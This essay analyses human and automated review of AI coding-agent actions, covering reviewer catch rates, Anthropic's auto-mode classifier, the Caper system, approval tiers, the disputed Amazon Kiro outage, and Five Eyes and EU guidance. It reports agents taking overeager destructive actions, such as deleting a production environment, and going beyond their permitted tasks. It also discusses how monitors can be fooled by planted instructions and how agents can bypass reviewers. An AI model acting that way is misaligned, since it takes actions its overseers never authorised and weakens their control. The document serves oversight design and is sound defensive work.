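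The groups were small, with 12 participants in one and 6 in the other. Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. The difference between 50% and 9% remained statistically significant after they allowed for the difficulty of each task, but other researchers should repeat the test before anyone designs a procedure around the result.

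### Losing the skill to judge

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the rare situations it can't handle. Operators therefore need their skills most when they have had little chance to use them. An engineer at the storage company who once deleted volumes by hand would know that closed accounts rarely have recent activity. After three years of approving an agent's deletions, the engineer may no longer think to check for it, and a newer colleague may never have learned to.

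In the Singapore experiment, people more skilled in Python caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often hand work to AI agents were not measurably better or worse at checking it. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether they had lost any skill, but one person in an earlier round of interviews said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

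The developer survey gives little evidence that people who review code carefully or know the risks are also more careful when approving agent actions. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but they still found the association after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

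Respondents described their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents finished implausibly fast. Still, the survey is relevant to the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose. About a third of respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

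### Green's argument against oversight policies

If reviewers perform this badly, requiring human review may do more than fail to help. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms. Ben Green, who studies the fairness of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that such policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. His argument has four steps:

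1. The policies allow a government to use an algorithm in its decisions on condition that a person oversees it.
2. This condition protects the public only if the person can notice the algorithm's errors and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this.
4. The condition therefore provides little protection, but it gives the system legitimacy that it would not otherwise have.

Green wrote about government decisions, such as those that affect a person's benefits or liberty, but the argument also applies to the storage company. The company might reassure customers by telling them, truthfully, that an engineer approves every deletion. Its managers might even decide that this approval makes the 30-day delay before permanent deletion unnecessary. If the engineer catches 5% of errors, the company would be replacing a strong safeguard with a weak one.

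The first two steps are hard to dispute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that, under the Act, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness doesn't remove the bias. The fourth step depends on how people use the policy, and an organisation that treats review as one precaution among several can avoid the trap.

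Most of the disagreement is about the third step. People may be unable to do the job as organisations now design it, yet able to do a better-designed one. *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a notice from Green's university, quotes Green himself as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Schedules and caseloads can change, so defenders of human review propose fewer requests, better evidence, planted test cases and more time.

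### Fewer requests and better evidence

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent is running. They estimate that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's results suggest that the benefit would be limited, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start of a session, when they should have been least tired.

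A filter that removes mostly safe commands from review could also help by making dangerous commands a larger share of those that remain. Suppose again that 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, and that the filter blocks 83% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic reported for its classifier in March. If the company sends the blocked commands to a person, that person receives about 48 requests, of which 8 are dangerous. One request in six should then be refused, up from one in a thousand. The filter lets the other 2 dangerous commands through without review.

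Giving reviewers better evidence might help more than having them read the prompt more carefully. A permission prompt usually shows the command, but the effects often depend on something else. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears away old build files and compiles a program again. A project file that the command doesn't display determines what gets deleted, which may be only temporary files in one project but the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer can't tell these two cases apart from the prompt alone.

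The Caper system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the model refused.

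To test the idea, the researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that used the same command but a harmless tool. When the approving model had only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. With the report of observed effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and the model blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. The extra evidence reduced both kinds of error, whereas a reviewer who only becomes stricter prevents more harm by blocking more safe commands.

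The reviewer in this test was a model, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. The reviewer also has to understand the report of effects. With a weaker model as the reviewer, the report still cut the share of twins that were blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A person without the relevant skill might likewise be reassured by a report that should alarm them.

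In the developer survey, people who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change) less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. Diffs may give people something definite to check, or careful people may be more likely to inspect them. The storage company could similarly show, beside each volume, the date of the customer's last payment and the last time a program read the data. The 50 live volumes would then be easy to spot, provided that the payment date didn't come from the stale records.

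### Planted tests and time to decide

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers perform by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that will never run. This gives it a catch rate for its own staff on its own systems, which Anthropic's experiment doesn't provide. Reviewers also see dangerous prompts more often, which may keep them attentive.

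To be reasonably confident that a reviewer catches more than 90% of dangerous commands, the company needs to see the reviewer catch 29 planted commands in a row. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% has a chance of 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, of doing so. The company can pool the results of several reviewers, but then it learns only their average. The planted commands must also resemble real mistakes. If they are all crude attempts to erase a disk, reviewers will learn to recognise the tests and go on approving commands that target the wrong volume.

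Feedback may also improve performance. In the Singapore experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before they began the second round, and their catch rate for silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of the rise, since no group continued without feedback. If the alertness that follows a failure really fades after one uneventful task, a company would have to plant tests often to maintain it.

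The simplest proposal is to give reviewers more time, and the same experiment gives it some support. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of time, because a person who finds a defect then needs several minutes to fix it. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A compulsory delay before reviewers can approve a command would not necessarily have the same effect, since they could spend it doing something else.

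Giving reviewers more time per decision is realistic only if they have far fewer decisions to make, so this proposal depends on the proposal to ask them less often. At two minutes per deletion, an engineer would need 40 hours to review 1,200 deletions, but only 40 minutes to review a first batch of 20.

These replies weaken Green's third step but do not refute it. They give reasons to think that people could review well under the right conditions, but none of these studies tested reviewers who had few requests, good evidence, enough time and regular planted tests all at once. An organisation has no basis for relying on its reviewers until it has measured how well they perform, and to that extent Green is right about any policy that only requires a person to be present.

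### How an automated reviewer decides

The classifier clearly outperformed the testers, so the storage company might prefer to let it review actions instead. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the current project without review by the classifier. The classifier reviews most riskier actions, including shell commands and web requests, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them.

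The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt. Only the actions it blocks go on to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

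At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the contents because attackers may have planted instructions there. But this leaves the classifier with less evidence. If an agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

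After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several error rates for this classifier:

| Test | Dangerous actions the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions (March 2026) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (March 2026) | 5.7% |
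| 1,053 commands planted in the tester study (August 2026) | 11% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, after improvements (August 2026) | 7% |

The classifier caught 83% of the overeager actions and 89% of the planted commands. The 17% figure is the share of overeager actions it missed, so it isn't directly comparable to the 89% catch rate.

Some of that gap may be chance. With only 52 actions, a 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%, which includes 11%. Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August, for example by telling it whether a code repository is public. The actions differed too, since the planted commands were obviously dangerous, while most of the overeager actions that the classifier missed came with apparent consent, as in the force-push case.

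The 52 actions probably represent ordinary accidents better, although they may still overstate the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and they may be the hardest to catch. People had also caught some of the 52 themselves. Nobody has reported how the 1,053 testers would have done on these actions, so the comparison of 13.6% with 89% holds only for obvious danger.

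### An outside test of auto mode

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode and found it did much worse when the danger was hidden. Of their tasks with harmful tools, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran with no approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks from another group, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approving model, reduced harm on the tasks with hidden dangers to 6.9%.

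The researchers were testing their own product against its competitors, and they ran each task only once. They also used an OpenAI model as the classifier, whereas Anthropic uses one of its own, so their rates don't describe the service customers receive. But a better model would have the same problem if the command text were identical in the safe and the dangerous case. The storage company is the clearest example of this problem, because every deletion on the list matches the request.

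Caper can restore files inside its isolated copy, but it can't recall an email or undo a change to an outside service. It would also miss a tool that waits a week before doing harm.

Wang and colleagues object to automated reviewers on more general grounds. A model has to infer what the user wants from a request that is often vague, and it can't supply information the user never gave. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that guards it. In their view, only the user can settle what they meant. As of April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model that checks each action against the user's stated goal.

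That last point is much weaker now, because Anthropic's classifier does something very close to this and is the default for many users. The point about intention is stronger, but it supports asking people what they want and doesn't show that they can recognise a dangerous command. A user who knows whether "old branches" included those on the shared server may still have no idea what a long line of shell code will do to those branches.

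Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if it refers to a different kind of review, in which someone who knows the system examines one important change with the relevant records open. Anthropic drew this distinction in March, when it wrote that auto mode might be a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action before approving it. It has not published a catch rate for such reviewers, so a company that follows the advice should plant a few test commands to measure how many its own reviewers catch.

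## Where to place human review in a workflow

Suppose the storage company's engineers can spare one hour a night for review. They could spend it on the specification, the list of 1,200 volumes, individual deletions or the next morning's log. If they review early, they can change almost anything but have to judge what is intended, because the real effects appear only later, when it may be impossible to reverse them.

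### Six points of review

| Point of review | What the reviewer can still change | What only a person can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The goal, the targets, the limits, and whether to automate at all | Intent: what the company wants |
| Plan | Any target or step, before the run changes anything | Context that no record contains |
| Each action | That action and the ones after it | A judgement on whether a permitted action is wise at this moment |
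| Just before an irreversible step | That step, and any earlier steps that are still reversible | Authority to accept a permanent loss |
| Live monitoring | Actions that have not run yet | Recognition of trouble for which nobody set an alarm |
| Afterwards | Later runs, and effects that are still reversible | Responsibility towards the people harmed |

The user's intent matters most at the specification stage, because every later step depends on the specification. Wang and colleagues, who think that only the user can settle what a request means, cite research in which agents that could ask clarifying questions succeeded up to 74% more often on vaguely described tasks. The research measured task completion rather than accident prevention, but it suggests that asking questions at the start is worthwhile.

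Context matters more when reviewing the plan. A salesperson may have promised a departing customer an extra month to collect its data without writing this down. Neither the billing test nor an automated reviewer could find the promise, but the salesperson would recognise the customer's name on the list.

For single actions, Podala Narasimha points out that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. Restarting a shop's payment program may satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea in the busiest hour of the year.

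A reviewer needs authority as well as skill. A junior engineer may fully understand a deletion but have no right to decide that the company can do without the data. If the reviewer can't refuse the action, or can't accept the loss on the company's behalf, requiring their approval only adds a delay.

Review after an action can still help if the action is reversible. An auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen volumes against the bank's records the next morning has about a 93% chance of picking at least one of the 50 live ones. The auditor can then save nearly everything if the company keeps deleted volumes for 30 days, but can't recover the data if the company permanently deleted the volumes at 2 a.m.

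### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the work is faulty, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, *L* is the loss that stopping the work would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose one change in 100 is faulty, the reviewer catches 40% of faulty changes, and stopping one saves $50,000. Reviewing a change is then worth 0.01 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $200 on average. If the review takes 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour and the delay does no harm, it costs $40, so the company should do it. If a faulty change would lose only $200, the same review is worth 80 cents, which is less than it costs.

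| Catch rate | Avoidable loss | Value of the review | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50,000 | $200 | Yes |
| 13.6%, as among Anthropic's testers | $50,000 | $68 | Yes |
| 5%, as late in their sessions | $50,000 | $25 | No |
| 40% | $200 | $0.80 | No |

Even a poor reviewer can therefore be worth paying when the stakes are high. But if the company responds to the $200 figure by ordering 100 such reviews a day from the same engineer, fatigue may lower the catch rate, and each review may then be worth less than it costs.

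The word "avoidable" also matters in this rule, because making an action reversible reduces the value of reviewing it. If the company can restore a deleted volume in an hour, a reviewer who stops the deletion saves the customer from an hour without service rather than from losing the data.

Reviewers also sometimes reject sound changes. If they reject 3% of them and each rejection costs $500 in delay, that adds about $15 to the average cost of a review.

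Few companies know how often their changes are faulty, but they can calculate how high the fault rate must be for review to be worth its cost. If reviewers catch 40% of faulty changes and each one they miss costs $50,000, a $40 review pays for itself when more than one change in 500 is faulty. An engineer can often say with confidence whether a workflow's fault rate is above or below that. The calculation uses averages, so a company that a single accident could bankrupt should pay for more review than the calculation justifies.

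### Limits of speed and volume

An engineer who spends two minutes reviewing each request can answer 240 in an eight-hour shift. If the agents send 300 per shift, the engineer has to either hurry or let the queue grow by 60 each shift. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of AWS's advice to people who build agents, recommends measuring the queue's length so that managers notice when requests pile up.

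Live monitoring is limited mainly by speed. The damage before a person intervenes is roughly the rate of the run multiplied by the person's reaction time. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute, so it would have deleted about 190 if someone had taken five minutes to notice and stop it. With a cap of 60 deletions an hour, the storage company would lose at most five volumes in the same time. A company that relies on monitoring therefore has to slow the run enough for a person to stop it before it does much damage.

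Per-action approval slows the run only if the reviewer takes time over each action. Someone who clicks "approve" once a second would get through 1,200 deletions in 20 minutes, whereas Atlassian's script would have needed about half an hour for the same number.

### Where the storage run needs a person

Even if the company uses the two-step deletion, in which the agent blocks each volume and a separate program destroys it 30 days later, the head of storage operations still has to write the specification. Somebody must decide, for example, whether a customer who has stopped paying but never closed the account counts as having left. Nobody can settle that from the records, because the question is about what the company owes its customers.

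Whether to review the nightly list is less clear. Since the blocked volumes are recoverable, a faulty list might leave 50 customers without service for a few hours. At $100 each, the avoidable loss is $5,000. Under the earlier assumptions, a review of the list costs $40 but is worth only $20, so the company can skip it on an ordinary night. But in the first weeks of the workflow, or after a change to the billing system, the chance of a faulty list might be one in ten, which would make the review worth $200. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends giving agents more independence in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

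Approving each block separately isn't worthwhile even tonight, when 50 of the 1,200 volumes are live. Each review takes two minutes and costs $2, but is worth only about $1.67 (50/1,200 × 40% catch rate × $100 at stake). A 40% catch rate is a generous estimate for a reviewer who sees only the command.

On the thirtieth day, the second program keeps any volume that shows signs of activity, such as a recent payment. The data is safe even if nobody looks at it, so the company needs a person only to release the volume for destruction, which takes authority and often a phone call to the customer.

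The remaining volumes show no sign of activity, and a final human review would cost far more than it saved for most of them, though it may be worthwhile for a few. If there is one chance in 5,000 that a hospital still needs its volume, and losing it would cost $1 million, a review that catches 40% of such mistakes is worth $80. At the same odds, reviewing a volume worth $1,000 is worth 8 cents.

### A sound approval request

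When the company does ask for approval of a list, the engineer should receive something like this:

| Part | Tonight's request |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Block access to the listed volumes and mark them for deletion in 30 days |
| Exact targets | 1,200 volume identifiers with account numbers, sorted by the date of the last payment the bank received |
| Difference, from a dry run at 1:40 a.m. | 1,200 volumes change from "active" to "blocked"; 50 belong to customers who paid within the past month |
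| Reason | The nightly deletion, ordered by the head of storage operations |
| Way back | One command restores any listed volume during the 30 days; engineers last tested it on Monday |
| Validity | This command and this list only, until 3 a.m. |
| If nobody answers | At 2:30 a.m. the request goes to a second engineer; at 3 a.m. the system cancels the run |

The line about the 50 recent payers is the most useful in the table because an engineer who saw it would almost certainly stop the run. The same information would have been easy to miss across 1,200 separate prompts.

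In Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, the request also includes the requester and the reason, and the gateway ties the approval to the call with a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and arguments. The gateway can compute the code again before running the command. If the agent has since added a volume to the list, the codes no longer match and the approval is no longer valid.

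A hash detects changes only in the data it was computed from. If the argument is a name pattern instead of a list of volumes, the hash stays the same even when the set of matching volumes changes. The request should therefore contain the volume identifiers themselves.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action. It recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the main points highlighted. Anthropic, by contrast, hides the agent's reasoning from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. People can be misled by a persuasive explanation too, so it would be safer to show them the action's targets, the changes shown by a dry run and the original request, quoted verbatim, before the agent's own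 explanation.

AWS recommends passing a request that nobody answers in time to a second reviewer and then falling back to a safe outcome, typically blocking the operation. Blocking suits a deletion, but the specification should name a different outcome for an urgent repair. The system should also record who answered and when, to help the company spot a reviewer who approves everything within a second.

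Some products let a reviewer approve a kind of operation once and don't ask again. AWS accepts this for truly routine work if each standing approval covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. It advises against unrestricted approvals because they remove human review from a whole class of operations. Standing approvals also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that only 2 of the 21 agent products they examined offered any way to narrow permissions again.

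### Approval levels by environment

The same command can need different treatment on a test system than on a live one. Podala Narasimha's design, published in October 2026, bases the level of approval on the type of action and the environment, such as dev (where engineers try things out), staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) or production (the live system).

| Type of action | Dev | Staging | Production |
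|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change or do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The last row covers production, where the agent can't delete anything, even with a person's approval. It has to draft the deletion as a proposed change to the files that describe the system. A person then reviews and merges the draft like an ordinary document, instead of making a quick decision about a prompt. Separate software carries out the deletion and keeps a history that helps people undo it.

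Podala Narasimha's sample rules are stricter than this table. They block an agent from deleting running programs in any environment, and they block restarts outside production, which the table allows.

AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility instead, but its two pages set different thresholds for approval. One allows low-risk, reversible actions to run without approval, while the other requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and allows only read operations to be fully automatic. Under the cost rule, the looser version is better, because an action that can do $200 of reversible harm rarely justifies even a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

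Any such scheme depends on sorting actions correctly. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could follow the same planted instructions and mark a dangerous action as harmless.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an AWS outage in which an AI agent had apparently made a production change without the usual second approval. Amazon disputes much of the story.

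The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper account based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. A senior employee described this outage and another, involving Amazon Q Developer, as small but "entirely foreseeable".

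Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It told The Stack that the engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

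The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about how long and how important the outage was, and whether to blame the AI. They agree that the permissions were too broad, which is the most important point for approval rules. The Financial Times describes an agent that inherited an engineer's permissions, which is compatible with Amazon's description of an engineer whose role had more permissions than it should have had.

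An approval rule can fail if it applies to only some of the routes a change can take. Suppose a company's usual release process requires a second person's approval, but an engineer's role also allows direct changes to production. The engineer may never make direct changes, out of habit or caution. An agent with the same role lacks that habit and caution, and it can take the direct route without breaking any technical rule.

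Kiro's default prompt is a weak substitute for a second approval, because it goes to the same engineer who started the task. The production system could instead refuse every deletion request that lacks a second person's approval, whichever tool or role sends it. The agent should also have its own identity. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent that works for a user can do only what both the user and the agent have permission to do. An engineer's overly broad role would then not widen the agent's permissions.

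After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If the rule covers only people, the gap that the Financial Times described remains.

A similar dispute followed in March, after Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, by the Financial Times' count. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links the trouble to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error affect more than it should have.

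### Three positions on approval

The best argument for having a person approve every action is that nobody can approve an agent's work in advance, because the agent changes its plans as it goes. Wang and colleagues, who don't themselves favour constant prompts, explain that new sub-goals appear during a task and outside conditions change unpredictably. Per-action approval covers even a command the agent generated seconds earlier. It also makes the agent wait when no reviewer is available, and it records who approved each change. This is probably the right method for an engineer who moves one hospital's database in ten commands, but it breaks down when there are hundreds of commands, for the reasons Anthropic's experiment showed.

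Others prefer to approve the plan and then monitor the run. A plan can reveal a pattern that no single command shows, such as a list of departed customers that includes 50 who paid recently. The reviewer also reads the plan while still thinking about the task, so the review doesn't interrupt other work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though not necessarily because they have spotted a danger.

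Monitoring is often too slow to help if the agent departs from the approved plan. A company can mostly solve this by allowing only the commands in the plan and requiring a new approval for anything else. This works well for a nightly deletion, where every target is known in advance, but it is awkward for diagnosing a fault, because each step depends on the result of the last.

The remaining position is that software should handle routine approvals and people should review only high-stakes actions. The main argument for it, made by AWS, is that people should decide only where their judgement changes the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that asks for confirmation only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%.

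They also cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But users approve many dangerous commands, so software that imitates them well will approve those commands too.

The strongest objection is that a rule can wrongly classify an action as routine. No person then sees the action, and nobody learns of the mistake until something breaks. For example, Google deleted the private cloud because a field had been left blank during set-up, which would hardly have looked like a high-stakes action. Software can easily recognise a deletion, but it can't always tell that the target is wrong.

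Wang and colleagues compare human approval to web browser warnings to answer the complaint that such approval can't scale. Most users once clicked through warnings about unsafe websites, and some people wanted to abolish the warnings. Researchers simplified the wording, showed warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and users' behaviour improved. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, and also for asking them fewer, better questions rather than having them approve every action.

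For most operational work, leaving routine approval to software is the best starting point, because reviewers can then concentrate on the actions where *p* × *c* × *L* is largest. It needs to be combined with plan review when many small actions add up to something serious, as they do on the storage company's list. Approval of every action suits short, dangerous jobs and workflows too new for anyone to know what is routine. This judgement is based on the drawbacks of each approach and on indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested their proposals on users, and AWS gives no measurements with its advice.

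### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It comes closest to reserving people for high stakes. Its section on human involvement asks organisations to:

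- let the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval
- prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without a person's prior approval
- add review or approval wherever an error would be costly, for example before system resets, outgoing network connections or the deletion of critical records
- hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has approved it
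- assign responsibility for errors clearly
- classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility

An agent that deletes a log removes the record an auditor needs to find out what else it did, and review afterwards is of little use without that record. The rule about logs is easy to overlook because deleting one rarely interrupts any service, so a system that sorts actions by immediate harm might treat the deletion as routine.

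Elsewhere, the agencies recommend controls throughout the workflow, including live monitoring with the power to interrupt, approval of decisions, and audits and a way to reverse actions after the task. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. They also advise organisations to test regularly whether an agent can bypass its human reviewers, the kind of gap the Kiro reports describe.

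The guidance is advice, not law, and it leaves each organisation to define "high impact". It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it also covers high-impact actions because the agencies are concerned that an agent with permission for a low-risk task could go on to do something riskier, as the agent that cleaned up the firewall logs did. Approval in this case is meant to stop an agent from going beyond its permitted work, not to make dangerous work acceptable.

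### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

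The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider must help them remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Only remote biometric identification systems need two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, and EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The article also sets no minimum rate for catching errors, so an organisation could give its overseers every power on the list without knowing whether they notice errors. Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies fully applies to such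 an organisation.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

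Much of the automation that companies run on their own computers will probably fall outside Article 14. The high-risk category covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes some digital infrastructure as well as road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway", in which a system must meet several conditions at once. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The storage company's alarm system could therefore be high-risk, but the agent that deletes its customers' data probably isn't.

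## Why four checks together differ from any one alone

The storage company could save effort by keeping only its best check. The argument for keeping all four has three premises:

1. Each check misses some errors.
2. Another check catches some of the errors that any one check misses.
3. Adding a check does not weaken the others much or cause much new harm.

If all three premises are true, the four checks together prevent more harm than any one alone. Incidents at Atlassian, Cloudflare and Knight Capital illustrate the first. The other two are open to dispute, and the size of the benefit depends on how often several checks miss the same error.

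### What each check leaves open

A specification can't allow for what its author didn't know, such as where the billing system gets its data. A reviewer who approves the list before the run can't know that a customer will reopen an account an hour later. A first batch tends to miss rare or delayed harm, and a final command may come only after customers have lost service.

The specification depends on what its author foresaw, the reviewer draws on knowledge from outside the records, and the first batch shows how live customers react. The final command works even if nobody knows the cause of the problem. This difference in evidence is the main reason to expect the checks to miss different errors. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, provide some experimental support. They scripted 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too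 many rows, and ran them on four kinds of database. One safeguard they tested restricted the script's permissions, following the database makers' advice. Another was a denylist, which blocks commands that match dangerous patterns.

The denylist and the restricted permissions did equally well in five of nine classes of mistake. The denylist did better in three and the restricted permissions in one, so neither made the other redundant. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the denylist, because the researchers wrote it alongside the list of mistakes.

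Backups restored all the lost data that the researchers were tracking. However, one mistake created a new administrator account, which remained on two of the databases after the restoration and could have allowed unauthorized access. Tighter permissions might have prevented this.

### The arithmetic of the nightly deletion

A rough calculation, using only assumed inputs, shows how much the storage company might gain. One nightly list in 100 is faulty like tonight's, with 50 live volumes among 1,200. A human reviewer of the plan misses 60% of faulty lists. A first batch of 20 volumes misses 42%, as in the earlier batch calculation, which assumes a perfect alarm. Recovery fails 5% of the time, because nobody notices the error within 30 days or the restoration doesn't work.

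Serious harm here means that all 50 customers lose their data permanently. If the checks fail independently of one another, the company can multiply the figures:

| Checks in place | Chance of serious harm per run | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Plan review | 0.01 × 0.6 | 1 in 167 |
| First batch | 0.01 × 0.42 | 1 in 238 |
| Recovery | 0.01 × 0.05 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Plan review and first batch | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.42 | 1 in 400 |
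| All three | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.42 × 0.05 | 1 in 7,900 |

With one run a night, recovery alone would allow such a loss about once every five and a half years, and all three checks together would allow one about every 22 years. Plan review and the first batch together are much less effective than recovery alone, so the number of checks is a poor measure of safety.

The specification doesn't have its own row because it changes the 0.01. If a billing test based on independent records removed nine out of ten faulty lists before the run, every chance in the table would be one-tenth as large.

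### Why recovery alone is not enough

The company has reason to keep the other two even though recovery is much stronger. Recovery works only if someone notices the error in time, and the 5% is a guess about people the company doesn't control, such as a customer who pays once a year and never opens the volume.

The agent's own report is also an unreliable warning. In another part of their study, Kaya and colleagues gave small language models database tasks that contained hazards. When an agent did damage, it failed to give a usable report at least one time in five, usually because it reached its step limit first.

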